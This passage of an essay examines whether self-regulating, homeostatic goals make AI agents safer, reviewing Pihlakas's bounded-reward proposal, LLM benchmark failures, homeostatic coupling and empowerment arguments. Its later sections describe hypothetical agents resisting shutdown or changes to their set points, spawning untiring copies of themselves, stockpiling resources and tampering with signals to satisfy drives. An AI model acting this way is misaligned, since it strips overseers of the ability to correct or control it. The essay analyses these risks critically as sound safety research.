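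All five tests need long recordings before and after training. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* warns that any stimulation can change synapses, and that the response to a given pattern drifts over time. *Random Neuronal Networks* offers a template. Its researchers monitored each culture for four hours, trained it for 30 minutes and monitored it for another four hours. Every 20 minutes they recorded nine minutes of spontaneous activity and then probed the culture with 20 stimulus patterns, 45 times each. This let them distinguish changes in overall activity from changes in particular pathways. A test of competing goals could record the culture's choices as a third measurement.

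UC Santa Cruz reports that Ash Robbins has released BrainDance, an open-source tool that lets biologists run closed-loop training without writing a game or a hardware interface. Yoked controls would be the best first test because they need no drugs or lasting memory. If the cultures that controlled their feedback did no better than their yoked partners, there would be no trained skill for a competing goal to redirect.

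## Do self-regulating goals make a learner safer?

A drive may compete with the trainer's goal, but some AI safety researchers want to give artificial agents drives on purpose, because an agent with a set point has a reason to stop. One such group, the research collective Three Laws, wants AI design to move from "maximise forever" towards "maintain a healthy equilibrium".

### Goals that an agent can meet

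Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, starts from a familiar worry about agents that maximize one quantity without limit. In the usual thought experiment, an agent built to make paperclips never has a reason to stop, and eventually it sacrifices everything else to make more of them. Pihlakas argues that animals don't usually behave like this, because too much food or heat harms them just as too little does. An artificial agent would have the same kind of goal if its reward were

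reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the importance of need i. This is minus a weighted sum of squared deviations, so the highest possible reward is zero. The table compares an agent that earns 1 for every paperclip with one that has a target of 100.

| Paperclips so far | Maximizer's gain from one more | Regulator's gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 199 |
| 90 | 1 | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |
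| 100 | 1 | −1 |
| 200 | 1 | −201 |

Having several needs also limits how far an agent pursues any one of them. Suppose an agent lacks 4 units of food and 4 of water and can obtain 4 units in total. If it obtains only food, its squared deficits add up to 16, but if it obtains 2 units of each, they add up to 8. An agent that minimizes the sum of squared deficits therefore prefers the even split, while one that minimizes the sum of the deficits themselves has no reason to. The agent should tolerate some imbalance, though, because if it always addressed its largest deficit, it could spend most of its time walking between food and water.

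Pihlakas expects such an agent to finish its task and then rest. Its mistakes should also do less damage, because it has little to gain from extreme measures. The essay says safety rules should have a limit too, because an agent with an unlimited duty to be harmless might use up all its resources checking that it is harmless. For goals without a natural limit, such as making money, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, so that each further gain counts for less.

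### Can current learners follow a bounded goal?

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested standard learning algorithms in a grid world with an open area of 5 × 5 squares. In one task, more food was always better. In others, the agent had to keep its food level, or its food and drink levels, within a range. Each algorithm trained for about a million steps and was then tested on new layouts for 100 episodes of 400 steps. Pihlakas repeated this 100 times. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, got one practice episode and one test. The table gives average scores, using the best of three network designs for each algorithm.

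| Agent | More food is better | Food in range | Food and drink in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C, another standard algorithm | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The handwritten rules show that the bounded tasks were solvable, but every learner did about as badly as the random agent. Even when the layout never changed, the best average score for keeping food in range was −72.91. In the terms used for CoinRun, the reinforcement learners failed to learn these tasks.

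Some agents probably scored badly because they ate and drank nothing, rather than because they were greedy. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two, and several A2C agents got the same two scores in the fixed layouts. An overeating agent's score should depend a little on how long it took to reach the food, so these agents would be unlikely to match so exactly if they had overeaten. Greed did hurt in another task, where food regrew slowly if the agent ate it too fast. The random agent beat all the others there because it took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

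*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, purely numerical tasks without the grid. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step it chose how much to consume, then received the new levels and a reward that correctly penalized both excess and deficit. Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target, but when they had to manage two, they often started well and then failed.

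In one run, GPT-4o mini had pushed the second quantity about 300 units above its target by step 30. It then added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. The second quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target, while the first was only 3 units off. In another run, the model regulated both quantities for about 40 steps before it started overshooting one.

Another task had two goals with diminishing returns and no upper limits, and the model could divide at most 10 units between them per step. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits but was putting everything into the first goal by step 11, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance helped, but not always. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini moved one unit per step from an even split to 0 and 10, and it was still choosing that split at the end.

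Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing a single objective when a task confuses them, and that they may also be copying patterns in their own earlier answers. The second explanation fits these runs well, because a text predictor would naturally continue sequences like 15, 20, 25 and 5, 4, 3. If so, the models are better described as following a fixed rule than as pursuing a goal, although from outside the behaviour looks like goal misgeneralization. Hiding a model's past answers while still showing it the current levels would help distinguish the two explanations.

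It is also unclear how common these failures are. Some runs succeeded to the end. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta prefer individual runs to averages because failures start at different steps and can favour either objective. That is a good reason not to average, but a count of failed runs would have avoided the problem. Both models are also far behind current ones, and they received the bounded goal through a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about an agent trained on such a goal. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent that had learned a bounded goal would be safer.

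### Vulnerable bodies and shared needs

In these benchmarks, a bad food level only lowers a score. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines whose regulated variables affect their survival. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which Man co-wrote, builds on that proposal and gives agents "vulnerable" bodies, meaning that an agent in bad condition is less able to look after itself. In one of its simulations, an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move to get food.

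Some researchers hope that vulnerability would make machines easier to understand and more caring. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio (2025), argue that a machine facing damage and death would share a predicament with people, while a machine without these limits might develop motives alien to biological life.

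*Homeostatic Coupling* tested when such agents help each other. In its simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, could either eat or pass food to a Partner, which could do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy was high or low, and at each step high energy became low with a probability of 0.1. The episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor's drive was

D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner).

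An agent with low energy had a drive of about 3, and one with high energy had a drive close to 0. A hungry Partner therefore added about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive when w = 0.5 and nothing when w = 0.

The researchers ran each condition 20 times, and Possessors learned to share only when the drives were coupled. Uncoupled Possessors did not help even when they could see the Partner's hunger. Coupled Possessors that could see it were better at passing food when the Partner needed it, while those that couldn't fed the Partner indiscriminately.

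In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food across a small grid and infer the Partner's energy from an outward expression, using what it had learned about its own expressions. Pairs lasted about 350 steps without coupling and about 2,150 with it. When a coupled Possessor also received information about the Partner's state as an input to its decisions, pairs lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps.

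These agents helped because the researchers had put the Partner's need into their drive. This is useful to a designer, but it doesn't show that vulnerability alone leads to care. If anything, the results suggest that it doesn't, since uncoupled Possessors let the Partner die even though its death ended the episode for both agents. But this isn't a clean test, because the agents were rewarded only for reducing their drive and received no penalty when the episode ended.

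Coupling could also go wrong in a more capable agent. If the agent judges a person's needs from their expression, it can lower its own drive by changing the expression without meeting the need. The simulated agents could not do this, but it would closely resemble the tampering in *Satisfied, Not Solving*.

### From staying alive to seeking control

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that care could also develop from self-preservation. They begin with an agent whose sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the physical world and can break. Unless it acts to prevent this, the agent drifts towards terminal states, where nothing it does makes any difference. Its homeostatic drive is to avoid these states. They argue that in an unpredictable world, it can avoid them for longest by keeping control over everything that affects its survival.

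They call this control empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. In a world without chance, the usual definition comes down to

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach within a given time).

An agent that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. In a terminal state it can reach only one, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that keeps its empowerment high therefore avoids death and situations that leave it few options.

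Other agents can add to these options or take them away. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that cooperation usually creates more options than conflict, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to protect others' ability to act. They also expect such an agent to avoid drastic actions it can't undo.

The derivation shows that a dead agent has no empowerment, but not that a living agent needs as much empowerment as possible. An animal in a safe enclosure may have fewer options than a wild one and still live longer. The argument that an agent seeking control will also care for others requires the agent to depend on them, and Christov-Moore and colleagues limit part of the argument to "sufficiently interdependent" settings. A machine that could power and repair itself would have less reason to protect people's options. Its caution about irreversible actions would also protect its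 own future before theirs.

AI safety researchers would recognise the first half of this argument as a hazard. They have long worried about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. Homeostasis can lead to much the same behaviour, because being switched off is a terminal state for an agent that does not expect anyone to restart it. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might resist shutdown or correction, but they reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. No experiment they cite tests this. A need to survive can also bring agents into conflict with people. *Survival Games* is a benchmark for this situation, in which language models need food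 to live and may face choices about deception or theft.

A bounded goal does not remove the incentive to seek control. The regulator in the paperclip table has nothing to gain at 100, but only if it is certain that the number is 100 and will stay there. Otherwise,

expected squared error = (average error)² + variance,

so an agent that is on target on average can still gain by reducing the variance, for instance by guarding the paperclips.

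A commenter on Pihlakas's essay describes an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds effort unpleasant, so it doesn't build a fortress around the bin. But it can easily rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy will work tirelessly to make it ever more certain that the bin holds exactly 100. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an easily satisfied AI may find it just as easy to build a harder-working mind to do the job.

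Pihlakas replies that an agent with several needs would have to consider what the copy might do to its other needs, and that people would hold the agent responsible for the copy's actions. Pihlakas also presents homeostasis as only one of several necessary properties. The reply works if the agent's needs cover everything the copy could damage, but listing all those needs is the original problem of specifying what we want. Another commenter supports the design for agents of roughly human ability that can't make many copies of themselves, which seems easier to defend.

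### Set points, corrections and planning ahead

The case for bounded goals depends on the designer choosing sensible set points, because a bad one can make a regulator behave much like a maximizer. If the penalty is the square of the deficit d, gaining one unit reduces the penalty by 2d − 1. When the target is 1,000 but only 100 is achievable, the deficit never falls below 900, so each extra unit would reduce the penalty by at least 1,799. An extra unit toward a need with a deficit of 5 would reduce it by only 9, so the agent will neglect that need. Pihlakas recognizes this danger and proposes that agents abandon targets they can't reach without sacrificing everything else.

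Safety also depends on whether the trainer can change the set points later. Suppose an agent with a target of 100 learns that people plan to lower it to 50. If it judges the future by its present target, it expects a penalty of (100 − 50)² = 2,500 for every step at 50, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If it judges each step by the target in force at the time, it has no such reason, but it could gain by persuading people to choose a target that is easy to reach. Pihlakas wants agents that neither resist changes to their targets nor bring them about, and admits that the details still need work. Pihlakas's partial answer is that an agent that expects its targets to change has little use for long-term plans.

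The planning horizon affects the incentive to seek control as well. Suppose random disturbances add 4 to an agent's drive at each step, and a larger store of supplies would reduce this to 1. Getting the store adds 100 to the drive once. It then saves 3 per step, which is worth

3γ + 3γ² + 3γ³ + … = 3γ/(1 − γ).

For a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this comes to 27, so the agent leaves the supplies alone. With the same set point but γ = 0.99, it comes to 297, and the agent takes them. Pihlakas notes that a need can be bounded at any one moment and still be unbounded over time.

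A short horizon therefore makes a self-regulating agent safer, but it also makes the agent less useful for long tasks. It would also weaken the argument for care, because the agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe help others for the sake of their own distant future. The same foresight gives them a reason to stockpile supplies and avoid being switched off.

Living tissue meets only some of these conditions. Nothing suggests that cultured neurons plan ahead, so they are unlikely to seek control. But no designer chose their set points, and trainers can't yet adjust them without also affecting learning, because NMDA blockers affect both.
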